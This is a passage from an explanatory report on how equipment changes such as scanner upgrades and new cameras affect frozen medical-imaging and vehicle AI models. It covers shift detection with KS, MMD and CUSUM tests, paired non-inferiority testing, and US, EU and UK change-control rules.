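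Suppose the scanner in the worked example stays the same, but the clinic starts to see women with symptoms, and the share with cancer rises from 0.8% to 10%. The fixed threshold would rightly flag more women, 12.5% instead of 5.6%, and would still find 80% of the cancers. Alignment would push the share flagged back down to 5.6%, so the model would find only half of the cancers.

In ordinary screening, the risk is much smaller. If the share of women with cancer doubled from 0.8% to 1.6%, alignment would lower sensitivity by less than two percentage points, because nearly all the scores would still come from women without cancer.

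Differences among the healthy women probably matter more, since they affect most of the scores. Women screened on different machines can differ even within one national programme. In the UK data in *Assessing the generalisation of artificial intelligence across mammography manufacturers* (Hickman, Gomes and colleagues, 2025), women X-rayed on Siemens machines were on average more than two years older than those X-rayed on Hologic or GE machines, and had denser breasts. If age or density affects a model's scores, aligning Siemens scores to Hologic ones would also erase a real difference between the women.

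Roschewitz and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They suggest resampling the reference set to match the new share of cancers, if that share is known. They also recommend monitoring patient characteristics and waiting a few days before correcting a shift, so that someone can look for other causes. If the cause remains unclear, they advise against automatic correction.

### When the ranking is lost

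Neither alignment nor moving the threshold changes the order of the cases, so the AUC stays the same. Both methods can only change the balance between missed cancers and false positives.

Alignment may not correct for scores that have become worse at ranking women with cancer above healthy women. When the mean score of women with cancer drops to 1.5 in the worked example, 99.2% of the scores stay the same because they belong to healthy women. The share of women flagged falls only from 5.6% to 5.3%, so alignment has almost nothing to correct, but the share of cancers missed rises from 20% to 56%.

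Hickman and colleagues measured how much ranking can worsen. They trained three networks to recognise the quarter of women with the densest breasts. The first was trained on images of about 2,200 women from Hologic machines, the second on images of the same number of women from GE machines, and the third on an equal mixture of Hologic, GE and Siemens images.

The Hologic network had an AUC of 0.98 on new Hologic images, 0.90 on Siemens images and 0.56 on GE images. The GE network scored 0.97 on GE images but only 0.68 and 0.63 on the other two manufacturers' images. Five more networks, each trained on different Hologic images, scored between 0.974 and 0.982 on Hologic images, so chance in training doesn't explain the drops.

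With an AUC of 0.56, no threshold can separate women with dense breasts from the others well. If the scores followed normal distributions with equal spread, a threshold that found 80% of the women with dense breasts would also flag about 74% of the others.

The researchers don't know whether the detectors or the image processing caused the losses. Hologic and Siemens machines use the same type of detector, with 70 µm pixels, while GE's uses another material and 100 µm pixels. That fits the Hologic network's good result on Siemens images, but not the GE network's poor results on both, unless networks trained on coarser images are generally worse at reading finer ones.

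These networks were trained on mammograms from few women, and two of them on images from a single manufacturer's machines, so their losses are probably larger than those of commercial systems. *Performance of breast cancer risk prediction algorithms across mammography systems* (Rothwell, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested four algorithms that estimate a woman's future risk of breast cancer from a mammogram that human readers had cleared. The 112,621 mammograms came from two UK sites, one with Philips machines and one with GE machines. The AUC differed significantly between the machines for only one of the four algorithms. But predicting future cancers is hard, and the overall AUCs were only 0.65 to 0.72, so the algorithms had less ranking ability to lose.

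A developer can repair a lost ranking only by changing the images or the model. Translating images into the old camera's style recovered about a fifth of the lost agreement in the retinal study. Retraining on images from every machine in use is more direct. Hickman and colleagues' mixed network was probably the best of the three overall, with a 75% chance of being better than the Hologic network and a 96% chance of being better than the GE one. It still did worse on GE images than on Siemens images, and they suggest adding more GE images to its training data.

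## Detecting a change and testing a replacement

Retraining, score alignment and new thresholds all depend on someone knowing that the equipment has changed. In Scotland, researchers linked the jump in Mia's recall rate to a software upgrade only when they studied archived images. An operator can look for such changes as they happen by checking the version records attached to the data, the data itself and the model's outputs. An operator who knows about a replacement in advance can also test it before relying on it.

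### Version records

The simplest monitor checks each incoming image's record against a list of every combination of hardware model, firmware version and processing settings on which the model has been tested. It raises an alert on the first image from an unlisted combination, without needing any statistics or diagnoses.

A radiology team at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, uses a similar check to monitor 17 algorithms that together run more than 10,000 times a week (Cook, Klug and colleagues, *State of the AI*, 2026). The team gets an alert when a new scanner model appears or a numerical setting falls outside the range seen before.

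One of these algorithms outlines arteries in the neck and at the base of the brain on CT scans. It crashed more and more often during 2024, and specialists took a median of 44 minutes to deliver an outline without it, compared with 19 minutes with it. The crashes looked unrelated until the annual review, when the team found that many involved new photon-counting CT scanners. The algorithm still worked on some scans from those machines, but it crashed on the large images and thin slices that they often produce. The team therefore stopped sending it images larger than 512 by 512 pixels or slices thinner than 0.5 mm. Blocking all scans from the new machines would also have excluded usable ones.

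A version record contains only what the manufacturer writes into it. For their UK audit, Mackenzie and colleagues picked the relevant header fields from an initial 93. Some fields were empty, and in the researchers' experience, completed ones can contain errors. Version records also don't show gradual changes such as detector ageing.

A new version number does not necessarily mean that a model has become less accurate. *The impact of updated imaging software* examined several breast cancer models after an update to ultrasound software. Some worked well on images from both versions, while others generalised poorly.

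### Statistical tests on the data

A monitor can also compare the data itself. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares two sets of numbers, such as the average brightness of 1,000 old images and 250 new ones. For every value, it calculates the share of each set at or below that value, then finds the largest gap between the two shares. In the earlier worked example, where a new scanner adds 0.75 to every score, the largest gap is about 0.29. With 1,000 old and 250 new scores, chance produces a gap above 0.096 only 5% of the time, so the test would easily detect this change.

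The test handles one number at a time, but a network describes each image with hundreds or thousands of numbers, called features. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all of them together. It needs a measure of similarity between two images' features a and b, usually k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²), which is 1 for identical features and approaches 0 as they move apart. The constant σ sets how quickly it falls. Then

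MMD² = average k(old, old) + average k(new, new) − 2 × average k(old, new)

where each average runs over pairs of different images. If the new camera changes nothing, the three averages are about equal and MMD² is close to 0. If the average similarity is 0.6 within each group but only 0.5 between the groups, MMD² is 0.2. To find out whether chance could explain this value, software pools the images, splits them at random many times and recalculates MMD² for each split. It reports a shift if fewer than 5% of the random splits give a value as large as the real one.

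Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) compared the two tests in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, using a public collection of US mammograms from six scanners. They monitored a model that classified breast density, and simulated equipment changes by varying the share of images from each scanner. They repeated every test 200 times. With 1,000 reference exams and 250 new ones, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the model's outputs detected 25% of the changes. MMD on image features detected at least 80%, unless the features came from an untrained network.

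The choice of features mattered as much as the choice of test. Networks that had learned without labels gave the best results, including one trained only on everyday photos. A network trained with labels for one task tends to keep the information that task requires, which may not include traces of the scanner. This could explain why an earlier retinal-image study cited by the researchers found MMD less accurate than tests on the model's outputs.

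The number of exams determines how quickly such a test can respond. Each of the five machines in the Scottish study took about 72 mammograms per week, so collecting 250 from one upgraded machine would take three and a half weeks. A car's camera delivers 250 frames within seconds, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the monitor has to wait until the car has driven through different streets. Drones may need an answer during the flight, and *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) argues for judging detectors on decision time as well as accuracy.

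In the mammography experiment, about 5% of tests with no change raised a false alarm, as intended, though the rate was slightly higher for the output test. At 5%, weekly tests on five machines would produce about 13 false alarms a year. A stricter limit would reduce that number but delay the detection of real changes.

Ordinary variation can also set off a monitor. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses features from general-purpose vision networks to monitor driving images, and names lighting and weather as the typical causes of shift. If the reference images all come from daytime, the monitor may raise an alarm every evening. To detect a camera change, an engineer would need to compare new images with reference images taken in similar lighting and weather.

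Small statistical changes in images can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) repeated a standard benchmark of shift tests, using 1,000 images per test, and included adversarial changes, which are tiny alterations calculated to make a classifier fail. On a set of small colour photos, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests detected none of these changes and MMD detected 7%. A new camera wouldn't produce alterations aimed at the model, but the result shows that the absence of an alarm isn't evidence that accuracy is intact.

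A clear statistical change can also be harmless. Clalit, an Israeli health provider, uses a model with 48 inputs to predict which patients will need hospital care. In March 2023, the test kit for one input, a blood enzyme, changed. Clalit's monitor detected the shift in mid-2023, according to *A global log for medical AI* (2025). The enzyme had too little weight in the model for the change to matter much, but a similar change in a more important input could have altered the predictions.

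When a test detects a shift, the cause may be a change in the patients. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues use the model's outputs to estimate the new share of patients with the condition, then resample the reference images to match it and run the tests again. They attribute the shift to that share if the difference disappears, and to a change in the images if it persists. With 500 new images, or 250 mammography exams, this procedure correctly identified an average of 89% of equipment changes. It can't distinguish a new scanner from other changes in the patients, such as more women in a set of chest X-rays, but the version record can help to do so.

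### The model's output rate

The third signal is how often the model gives a positive output. One way to monitor it is a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which keeps a running total that rises when the model flags a case and falls when it doesn't, but never drops below zero. Suppose the model normally flags 10% of women, and the operator wants to detect a doubling of the odds, which corresponds to 18.2%. The steps are

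flagged: ln(0.182 / 0.100) = +0.60

not flagged: ln(0.818 / 0.900) = −0.095

At the normal rate, the total tends to fall by 0.026 per woman, so it stays near zero. If the rate jumps to 30%, the total rises by 0.11 per woman on average and passes an alarm level of 6 after about 53 women. False alarms would occur less than once per 10,000 women. Mia's recall rate rose by roughly this much on the four upgraded Scottish machines, so a separate chart for each machine would probably have raised an alarm within a week of the upgrade.

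Each machine needs its own chart. Suppose one of five machines starts adding 0.75 to every score. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov gap for that machine is 0.29, and the alarm limit for its 72 exams from one week is 0.17, so the test detects the change. If the operator pools the week's 358 exams from all five machines, the gap shrinks to 0.06 and the limit is 0.08, so the test misses it. *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025) found, in a simulation with real breast images, that monitoring each hospital separately improved the F1-score, which combines precision and recall, by 1.4 to 10.3% over pooled monitoring.

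In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026), Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues ran CUSUM charts on two commercial AI systems for chest X-rays. They adjusted the expected rate of each finding for age and sex, and simulated 5,000 sequences of cases to set limits with a false-alarm probability of about 5%. The charts produced few alarms. The X-rays came from archives and the study didn't stage any scanner change, so it can't show how quickly the charts would detect one. Results came from only one of the two sites, because the platform kept its raw monitoring data for only 30 days and the team missed that deadline at the other.

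Charts of a model's accuracy would be more informative, but they require diagnoses. In simulations, *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) used a CUSUM chart to detect drops in a model's sensitivity, with few false alarms and short delays. A real screening service has to wait for biopsies, and if a woman with cancer wasn't recalled, it may not find out until the next screening round.

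Kelly and colleagues therefore used recall rates when they monitored the Google system in London. They required the AI's rate to be no more than two percentage points above the first human reader's. The human rate is a useful comparison because more illness would probably raise both rates, whereas in Scotland only the AI's rate jumped. But both rates varied so much from week to week that the researchers warn drift will be hard to detect when so few women have cancer.

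A drop in the output rate can also reveal a broken connection. At the Mayo Clinic, an algorithm's weekly runs fell to zero after a changed description in the headers of some MRI scans stopped them from reaching it.

Ranking accuracy can fall while the rate stays steady, as in the earlier example where only the scores of women with cancer drop. In that example, the largest gap between the old and new score distributions is only 0.003, so a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test would need about 400,000 women from each scanner to reach the alarm limit. MMD on image features could detect the new scanner much sooner, but it couldn't show how many cancers the model was missing.

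### Testing a replacement before use

The most direct test is to run the frozen model on a paired recording of the same scenes, like the one Bosch made with two lidar models on one car. This is easier in pathology laboratories, which can scan the same glass slide again. *A guide for the deployment, validation, and accreditation of clinical digital pathology* (Janowczyk, Ferrari and colleagues, 2026) recommends running a subset of slides on both systems. At Geneva University Hospitals, where the guide originated, a new scanner model requires full revalidation, while a replacement scanner of the same model needs only a limited equivalence check.

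*SCORPION* (2025) is a public dataset made by scanning 48 tissue slides on five scanners, aligning the images and cutting out ten regions per slide. This gives 480 sets of five matching images. Regions from one slide share the same tissue and staining, so the sets provide less evidence than 480 independent samples would.

*UWarp* (2025) describes a test with 50 tissue samples, five scans of each and 100 matching points per scan. The model's predictions for whole slides agreed better between scanners than its predictions for individual points, because averaging hides local disagreements. An engineer who needs the model to locate a tumour should therefore compare its predictions for individual points.

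Paired recordings leave out conditions or faults that didn't occur while both devices were running, such as snow or a faulty unit. On a car, the two mounting positions also add a small difference between the recordings. In breast screening, a paired recording would require X-raying each woman twice, which would double her radiation dose.

If only the ISP changes, an engineer can process stored raw images with both the old and new versions, much as Oala and colleagues did with microscope and drone images. The test doesn't cover anything that happens before the raw image is saved. For example, a new ISP that also controls exposure would have led to a different raw image. The test requires a software copy of the new ISP and an archive of raw images.

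Test charts and phantoms (objects that imitate part of the body) are cheap, and a technician can photograph or X-ray the same one before and after every update. Comparing the images can reveal changes in noise, sharpness, contrast and geometry before the new equipment records any real scene. The comparison doesn't measure the model's accuracy, and charts and phantoms only roughly resemble real scenes or breasts. Both images have to show the same individual phantom, because Mackenzie and colleagues found that TORMAM phantoms vary in construction.

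Finally, an operator can run the new hardware silently, recording the model's output without acting on it. A car would keep driving on input from the old cameras while the new ones record. In a hospital, radiologists would read the new machine's images as usual while the software stores the AI's output without showing it to them. The London run of the Google system, which covered 9,266 women at 12 sites, revealed the excessive recall rates before they could affect anyone's care.

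Silent running exposes a system to real lighting, patients and network faults, but it provides little information about rare outcomes. The London run included only 73 cancers found at screening, too few to measure sensitivity precisely. Silent running also doesn't show how people react to the output. In a car, the silent system doesn't steer, so the test can't show how one mistake would affect the next few seconds of driving.

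### A paired comparison

Suppose an engineer records 2,000 independent scenes with an old and a new camera. Each contains one pedestrian, and the frozen detector either finds the pedestrian or doesn't:

| | New camera: found | New camera: missed |
|---|---|---|
| Old camera: found | 1,680 | 120 |
| Old camera: missed | 80 | 120 |

The new camera loses 120 detections and gains 80, so detection recall falls from 90% to 88%. With l losses and g gains in n scenes,

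change = (g − l) / n = −40 / 2,000 = −2.0 points

standard error = √(l + g − (l − g)² / n) / n = √199.2 / 2,000 = 0.71 points

The 95% interval is the change plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or −3.4 to −0.6 points.

Before the test, the team has to set a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss it would accept, which here is 3 points. The new camera passes only if the whole interval lies above −3. It fails because the interval includes losses of up to 3.4 points.

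With about 3,900 scenes and the same rates of loss and gain, the interval would narrow to just inside the margin and the new camera would pass, though it would still be worse than the old one by an amount the team had agreed to accept.

If a replacement passes whenever a test finds no statistically significant difference, a smaller test makes passing easier. With 100 scenes, 6 losses and 4 gains, the exact McNemar test, which checks whether losses and gains are equally likely, gives a p-value of 0.75. The engineer would find no significant difference, although the confidence interval would run from −8.2 to +4.2 points. Blum and colleagues used the exact McNemar test to compare thresholds on the same mammograms.

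Pairing makes the interval narrower because the 1,800 scenes with the same result on both cameras add no random variation to the difference. If each camera had recorded its own scenes, one set might have contained more difficult pedestrians than the other:

| Design | Scenes recorded | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Paired | 2,000 | −3.4 to −0.6 |
| Separate, same number per camera | 4,000 | −3.9 to −0.1 |
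| Separate, as precise as the paired test | about 7,900 | −3.4 to −0.6 |

The advantage of paired samples grows when the detector makes more mistakes but still gives the same result with both cameras on most scenes. At 70% recall with the old camera and the same losses and gains, separate samples would need more than eight times as many scenes in total as paired samples.

These formulas assume independent scenes, as the guarantee for a held-out test does. When Kelly and colleagues compared the AI with human readers, they grouped screens by reader because one person's decisions resemble one another. An engineer could similarly group scenes by drive or slide. For measures such as mAP, which aren't averages over scenes, the engineer can draw thousands of random samples with replacement from the paired scenes and calculate how much the measure differs between the cameras in each sample.

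The margin also has to suit the measure. Kelly and colleagues allowed a loss of 5 percentage points in both sensitivity and specificity. The first reader's specificity was 95.2%, so a 5-point loss would have doubled the false positives, from 4.8% to 9.8% of healthy women. The AI's specificity was 94.3%, well within the margin, but it still produced about a fifth more false positives than the first reader.

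### Rare and dangerous scenes

Average recall can hide a serious failure in rare scenes. Suppose 20 of the 2,000 scenes show a pedestrian in dark clothes on an unlit road, and the detector finds all 20 with the old camera. If it misses ten of them with the new camera, recall over all scenes drops by only 0.5 points, well within the margin.

Even with no losses in those 20 scenes, the true loss rate could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 such scenes without a loss. If such scenes make up 1% of ordinary driving, the engineer would have to record about 30,000 scenes to collect 300 by chance.

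The alternative is a targeted set, which engineers can stage on a test track with both cameras running, although it covers only the dangers that someone thought of. Engineers should give this set its own margin and report it separately, because mixing 300 night scenes into the other 2,000 would distort the average.

In breast screening, the rare cases are the cancers. Kelly and colleagues estimate that keeping the uncertainty within 5 points requires 150 to 200 cancers found at screening for each group of women, which they equate with 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. At their own rate of 7.6 such cancers per 1,000 women, however, it would require about 20,000 to 26,000 examinations. A single new machine examining 72 women a week, the Scottish rate, would take more than five years to reach that number, so a service would have to combine data from several machines with the same hardware and software.

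## Change control for medical devices

Change control is the set of rules for when a manufacturer must retest a changed product or ask for a new approval. These rules determine whether anyone has to run the tests in the previous section. In medical imaging, they often apply to two products from different companies. Suppose company A releases a software update that makes the images from its mammography machines slightly sharper, and company B makes an AI that reads those images. Regulators treat the machine and the AI as separate medical devices, each with its own approval. A's update may change the error rate of B's AI, as happened with Mia in Scotland.

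### New submissions in the United States

Most imaging AI enters the US market through a 510(k), a submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) showing that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. FDA's agreement is called a clearance. The highest-risk devices need premarket approval, which is a fuller review.

After clearance, a manufacturer needs a new 510(k) only for a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", such as a significant change in design, or for a major change in the device's intended use. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) quotes this regulation in a footnote. The threshold is lower for devices with premarket approval, where any change affecting safety or effectiveness needs a supplement unless an exception applies.

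The manufacturer makes the initial decision about whether a change needs prior FDA review. If it concludes that the change does not, it reviews and approves the change internally and keeps a record.

"The device" is the product that company A is changing, so A has to ask whether sharper images could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of its mammography machine. If radiologists read the new images as well as the old ones, A could reasonably answer no. The question doesn't refer to software that another company sells to read the images.

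Company B's program has the same weights and threshold as before, so its device has not changed in a way that could trigger a submission.

### How a clearance names equipment

Clearances for imaging AI usually limit which equipment may supply the images. The limit appears in the indications for use, a short statement of what the device is for and which patients it may be used on.

Some indications-for-use statements name individual cameras. FDA cleared AEYE-DS, an AI that detects diabetic retinopathy, in 2022 for one retinal camera, the Topcon NW400, according to FDA records reproduced by Innolitics, a software consultancy. FDA (2024) cleared it again in April 2024, and the new statement adds the Optomed Aurora, according to Innolitics. EyeArt, a competing product, needed a new 510(k) with a prospective study to add the Topcon to the Canon cameras it already supported, and Innolitics lists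 the review at 226 days. Using either AI with a third brand of camera would fall outside its cleared indications.

Other statements are looser. DeepHealth's breast-screening AI, Saige-Dx, reads digital breast tomosynthesis (DBT), which uses X-rays from several angles to reconstruct the breast as a stack of thin slices. Its indications refer only to "compatible DBT hardware", but the list of compatible machines has grown one manufacturer at a time. AuntMinnie's *FDA clears DeepHealth SmartMammo AI algorithm* reports a first clearance in 2022 for Hologic systems and a later one for GE's Pristina. The August 2025 clearance, FDA (2025), covered an updated algorithm that DeepHealth had tested on 2,002 Hologic and GE exams. Siemens machines followed in June 2026.

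The test for the Siemens clearance, summarised by FDA (2026), used 2,425 exams: 1,402 from Hologic machines, 514 from GE and 509 from Siemens. It met its main goal, which was to show that including the Siemens exams did not make the AUC meaningfully worse, but this is a weak way to detect the kind of shift that occurred in Scotland. In the earlier worked example, adding 0.75 to every score more than tripled the share of healthy women flagged. If Siemens machines caused that shift, and cancers were equally common among each manufacturer's exams, the AUC for all the exams together would fall only from 0.962 to 0.955. DeepHealth also compared the manufacturers in secondary analyses and found similar trends, but the public summary doesn't give those figures or the margin that counted as "meaningfully worse".

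The indications statements for AEYE-DS and Saige-Dx don't mention software versions, though a user manual may be more specific. A Hologic machine remains the same model after an update, so a clinic that checks only the indications would not notice a problem.

### Changes approved in advance

Since December 2022, US law has allowed a manufacturer to agree on future changes with FDA when it first submits a device. The agreement is called a predetermined change control plan. A change that follows the plan needs no new submission, even if it would otherwise have required one. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the current edition of the guidance for AI devices, recommends three parts:

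- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance the device should have afterwards. It also states whether the change will apply to every copy of the product or only at certain sites.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model if necessary, test the result and release it. The manufacturer has to fix the pass mark for each test in advance.
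- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests keep the risks under control.

The guidance is not binding, but the plan is once FDA has authorised it. Departing from the plan would generally make the product "adulterated and misbranded", and selling such a product is illegal. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the August 2025 edition also covers labelling and quality-system duties. The December 2024 edition recommends that the label tell users about the plan, because a later update may change the device's performance or inputs.

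A plan can cover replacing a scanner. The 2024 text lists new sources of the same kind of signal, such as "different makes, models, or versions" of an imaging system. The inclusion of "versions" would let a manufacturer plan for updates to a machine as well as for new machines.

Two hypothetical examples in the guidance show how this might work. In the first, an AI that analyses skin lesions was validated with one camera, and the plan allows phones and tablets whose cameras meet a minimum specification. The manufacturer tests two new phones, finds that performance is statistically equivalent to the original, and adds them without a new submission. It could not add a thermal camera this way, because the plan didn't mention one. In the second, an AI that checks the position of feeding tubes on chest X-rays gains support for additional X-ray machines after a similar test.

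The performance test in the phone example does more to protect patients than the minimum specification, because phones whose cameras meet the same specification can still process a scene differently. The strictness of "statistically equivalent" depends on the equivalence margin. A phone that passes in March may receive new camera software in June, so the plan would have to specify whether the update counts as a new version that needs another test.

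A plan could also provide for a separate decision threshold for each software version, the remedy Kheiron applied to Mia. FDA allows changes that differ between sites if the plan describes the local conditions that justify them. For example, Company B could promise to collect a fixed number of exams after each update of a supported machine, compare recall rates and AUC with the old figures, and reset the threshold within predefined limits.

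In another of FDA's examples, a company retrains a ventilator AI as planned but has to use a different reference standard from the one in its protocol. It needs a new submission, even though the plan covered the retraining. If B's protocol called for 100 biopsy-proven cancers per software version and a clinic could supply only 66, B would face the same problem. The guidance also calls for a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, so FDA would probably not accept a general promise to adapt to any future update.

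The breast and retinal products above added equipment through new submissions instead. FDA's database entry for the November 2024 clearance of Saige-Dx has "No" in the field for an authorised plan, and the summary for the Siemens clearance doesn't mention one. Innolitics found no plan stated in the 2024 letter for AEYE-DS.

Company A could ask for a plan too, because the law also covers devices without AI. FDA's advice on writing one for such devices is less settled, and its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* still lists the guidance on plans for medical devices in general among the documents to finalise.

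A plan solves B's problem only if B knows that A has released an update, and FDA's guidance gives B no right to be told.

### "Significant change" under EU device law

In the European Union, both companies' products fall under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which sorts devices into classes by risk. X-ray machines are in class IIb, the second highest, and most diagnostic software is in class IIa or above. Manufacturers of these devices need a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to check them.

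The regulation has no single test like the American one. Under the usual certification route, in Annex IX, the manufacturer must tell its notified body about "any plan for substantial changes" to its quality management system or to the range of devices it covers. The notified body then assesses the plan and decides whether to audit again. The rule is stricter for class III, the highest class, where the notified body must approve any change that could affect the device's safety, performance or conditions of use.

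"Significant change" has a narrower, transitional meaning. Article 120 lets manufacturers keep selling devices certified under the EU's older directives until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the class. One condition is that the devices undergo no "significant changes in the design and intended purpose". Guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group counts a changed algorithm or a new diagnostic feature as significant, but not correcting an error.

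If A sells its machine under an old certificate, a new image-processing algorithm could end A's permission to do so, and A would need a full certificate under the 2017 regulation before selling the updated machine. A therefore has a strong commercial reason to examine its update closely. But that examination concerns A's own design and intended purpose, so A could conclude that the update is minor even if B's recall rate triples.

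### "Substantial modification" under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, adds a second layer for company B. Article 6(1) makes an AI system high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, under certain EU product laws and needs an outside conformity assessment. The Medical Device Regulation is one of these laws. (A conformity assessment is the check that a product meets the legal requirements before it goes on sale.)

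Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change to an AI system after it has gone on the market that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment". The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk AI or alter its intended purpose. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment for such a change.

The two conditions together leave room for something like the American plan. If B's original assessment described how it would set a new threshold for each software version of a mammography machine, a new threshold is a foreseen change. Article 43(4) explicitly makes the same allowance for systems that "continue to learn" after release. A frozen model doesn't continue to learn, so B would have to rely on the general definition in Article 3.

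Company A's update changes the images and may make the model much less accurate, but it isn't a substantial modification because it doesn't change the AI system. The Act deals with the loss of accuracy through other duties. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to keep an appropriate level of accuracy throughout their life, and Article 72 requires the provider, here B, to monitor performance after sale.

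None of these duties will apply to medical devices for some time. The Digital Omnibus on AI is a package of amendments negotiated in spring 2026. According to MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter*, the provisional agreement postponed the requirements for high-risk AI in products from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2028. The amendments were adopted on 8 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July, according to AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator.

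The negotiators also argued over whether the high-risk rules should apply to medical devices. In March the European Parliament voted to move the device regulations from Section A to Section B of the Act's Annex I, as IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”* describes. Section B laws are largely exempt from the high-risk requirements. The final deal left devices in Section A, and Taylor Wessing, a law firm, considers the question settled.

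This may change. On 16 December 2025, according to Osborne Clarke, the European Commission published a separate proposal to simplify the device regulations. The proposal contains the same move to Section B. If it becomes law, the high-risk requirements would apply to medical devices only if the Commission adopts a further act applying them, as Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* explains. B would then be regulated mainly under the Medical Device Regulation.

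Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that if a company lawfully sold at least one unit of a given type and model before the deadline, it can keep selling that type without meeting the AI Act's new requirements, unless it significantly changes the design after the deadline. Retraining the AI model for a new scanner in 2029 might therefore make an otherwise exempt product subject to the whole Act, which gives companies a reason not to retrain a model when it most needs it.

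The second concerns AI inside the X-ray machine, such as a neural network that removes noise. The provisional deal narrowed the term "safety component", so that functions which only assist users or optimise performance don't automatically count as high-risk. Mondaq suggests that this could cover medical-device AI features whose failure would not endanger anyone. A might argue that its noise remover is such a feature. The final wording and, eventually, the courts will determine whether that argument holds when another company's cancer detector depends on the output.

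### The United Kingdom

Great Britain left the EU before the 2017 regulation fully applied and still regulates devices under its Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which are based on the older EU directives. As in the EU, manufacturers of higher-risk devices tell the body that certified them about substantial changes. Since June 2025 they have also had stricter duties to monitor their products after sale. The EU's AI Act does not apply in Great Britain.

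The screening programme's own caution is the more specific constraint. A 2021 review for the UK National Screening Committee, which advises ministers, concluded that the evidence was not yet good enough to judge how accurate AI would be in breast screening. In February 2025 the government announced EDITH, a trial of several AI products with almost 700,000 women. Services that want to use AI before the programme adopts it have had to do so as research, under a protocol that can set its own rules on equipment. The Aberdeen team set such a rule for itself when it banned updates during the GEMINI study.

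Radiation law comes closest to requiring a test after an update. Employers must test X-ray equipment before its first use, at regular intervals, and after maintenance that could affect its performance. These tests protect the person being imaged from a wrong dose or a useless image. In breast screening, the routine protocol includes a person scoring a processed image of the TORMAM test object, but human readers are the least likely to notice the kind of change that affected Mia.

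Mackenzie and colleagues go further, calling for an acceptance test for every new AI product, including how well it handles varied images, and for monitoring throughout its life. They think a single clinic is unlikely to have enough labelled cases to retrain a model, although it may have enough to adjust the threshold. They also suggest that each screening unit set up all its machines in the same way to reduce the variation an AI encounters. They assign responsibility to AI suppliers, equipment manufacturers, physics services and screening units, but these are physicists' recommendations and are not binding.

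### One update under three sets of rules

Company A's sharper images now reach a clinic that uses company B's AI. The table shows what the general rules require of each party.

| | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A (X-ray maker) | Decides whether the update needs a new 510(k); records the decision | Informs its notified body if the change is substantial | Informs its certifying body if the change is substantial |
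| Company B (AI maker) | No new submission unless it changes the AI; handles complaints and reports serious harm | No new assessment unless it changes the AI; monitors performance after sale | As in the EU, without the AI Act |
| Clinic | Has a physicist evaluate the machine after major components change | Tests the machine after maintenance that could affect it; from August 2028, checks the AI's input data and reports problems to B | Tests the machine after maintenance that could affect it |

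No cell includes a requirement for A to notify B, or for anyone to test the AI on the new images before the clinic starts using them. In Europe, B's monitoring duties should eventually reveal a jump in the recall rate, but how soon depends on whether B can see the clinic's results.

A provision in Annex I of the Medical Device Regulation comes closest to obliging A to consider the AI. If a manufacturer intends its device for use in combination with other devices, the whole combination must be safe and "shall not impair the specified performance of the devices". B's AI is useless without an X-ray machine, so the clause clearly binds B. Whether it binds A depends on A's stated purpose for its machine. If A describes the machine as producing images for a radiologist, A can argue that the AI is B's concern. That argument weakens if A advertises the machine as ready for AI. It also weakens if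 AI reading becomes so common that ignoring it is hard to defend in a risk assessment, since manufacturers in the EU have to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as the intended use.

Article 25(4) of the AI Act similarly requires a written agreement between the AI's provider and any third party that supplies tools, components or processes "used or integrated in a high-risk AI system". The agreement has to give the provider the information and technical access it needs. On a generous reading, an X-ray machine's image processing is a process that B's system uses. But the clinic, not B, bought the machine from A, and the clause seems aimed at B's own suppliers, so A would have the stronger argument that it doesn't apply.

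American law offers less. The FDA's 2017 guidance on devices that exchange data recommends that manufacturers consider the products their devices will connect to, but it isn't binding. The 510(k) rule covers only the device that the manufacturer is changing.

The AI Act puts a clearer duty on the clinic. Article 26 requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system and controls its input data to ensure that the data is "relevant and sufficiently representative in view of the intended purpose". A clinic has some control over the input because it chooses its machines and usually agrees to updates. But to judge whether the new images are still representative, it would need to know what A changed and which versions B tested, and Mackenzie and colleagues found that manufacturers' release notes are "not always comprehensive".

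If the clinic raised the threshold on its own initiative after the update, it might be making a substantial modification, and it would then count as the provider under Article 25, with all of B's obligations. It would be safer to stop using the AI on the updated machine and ask B for a new threshold. B can supply one quickly if it planned for the case in its original assessment.

Only the clinic is sure to know about both products, and it can use its purchase contracts to fill some of the gap. It could require A to announce every update, describe any change to image processing and supply the same raw images processed by the old and new versions. B could then test its frozen model on the pairs before the update is used on patients.

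## Change control for vehicles and aircraft

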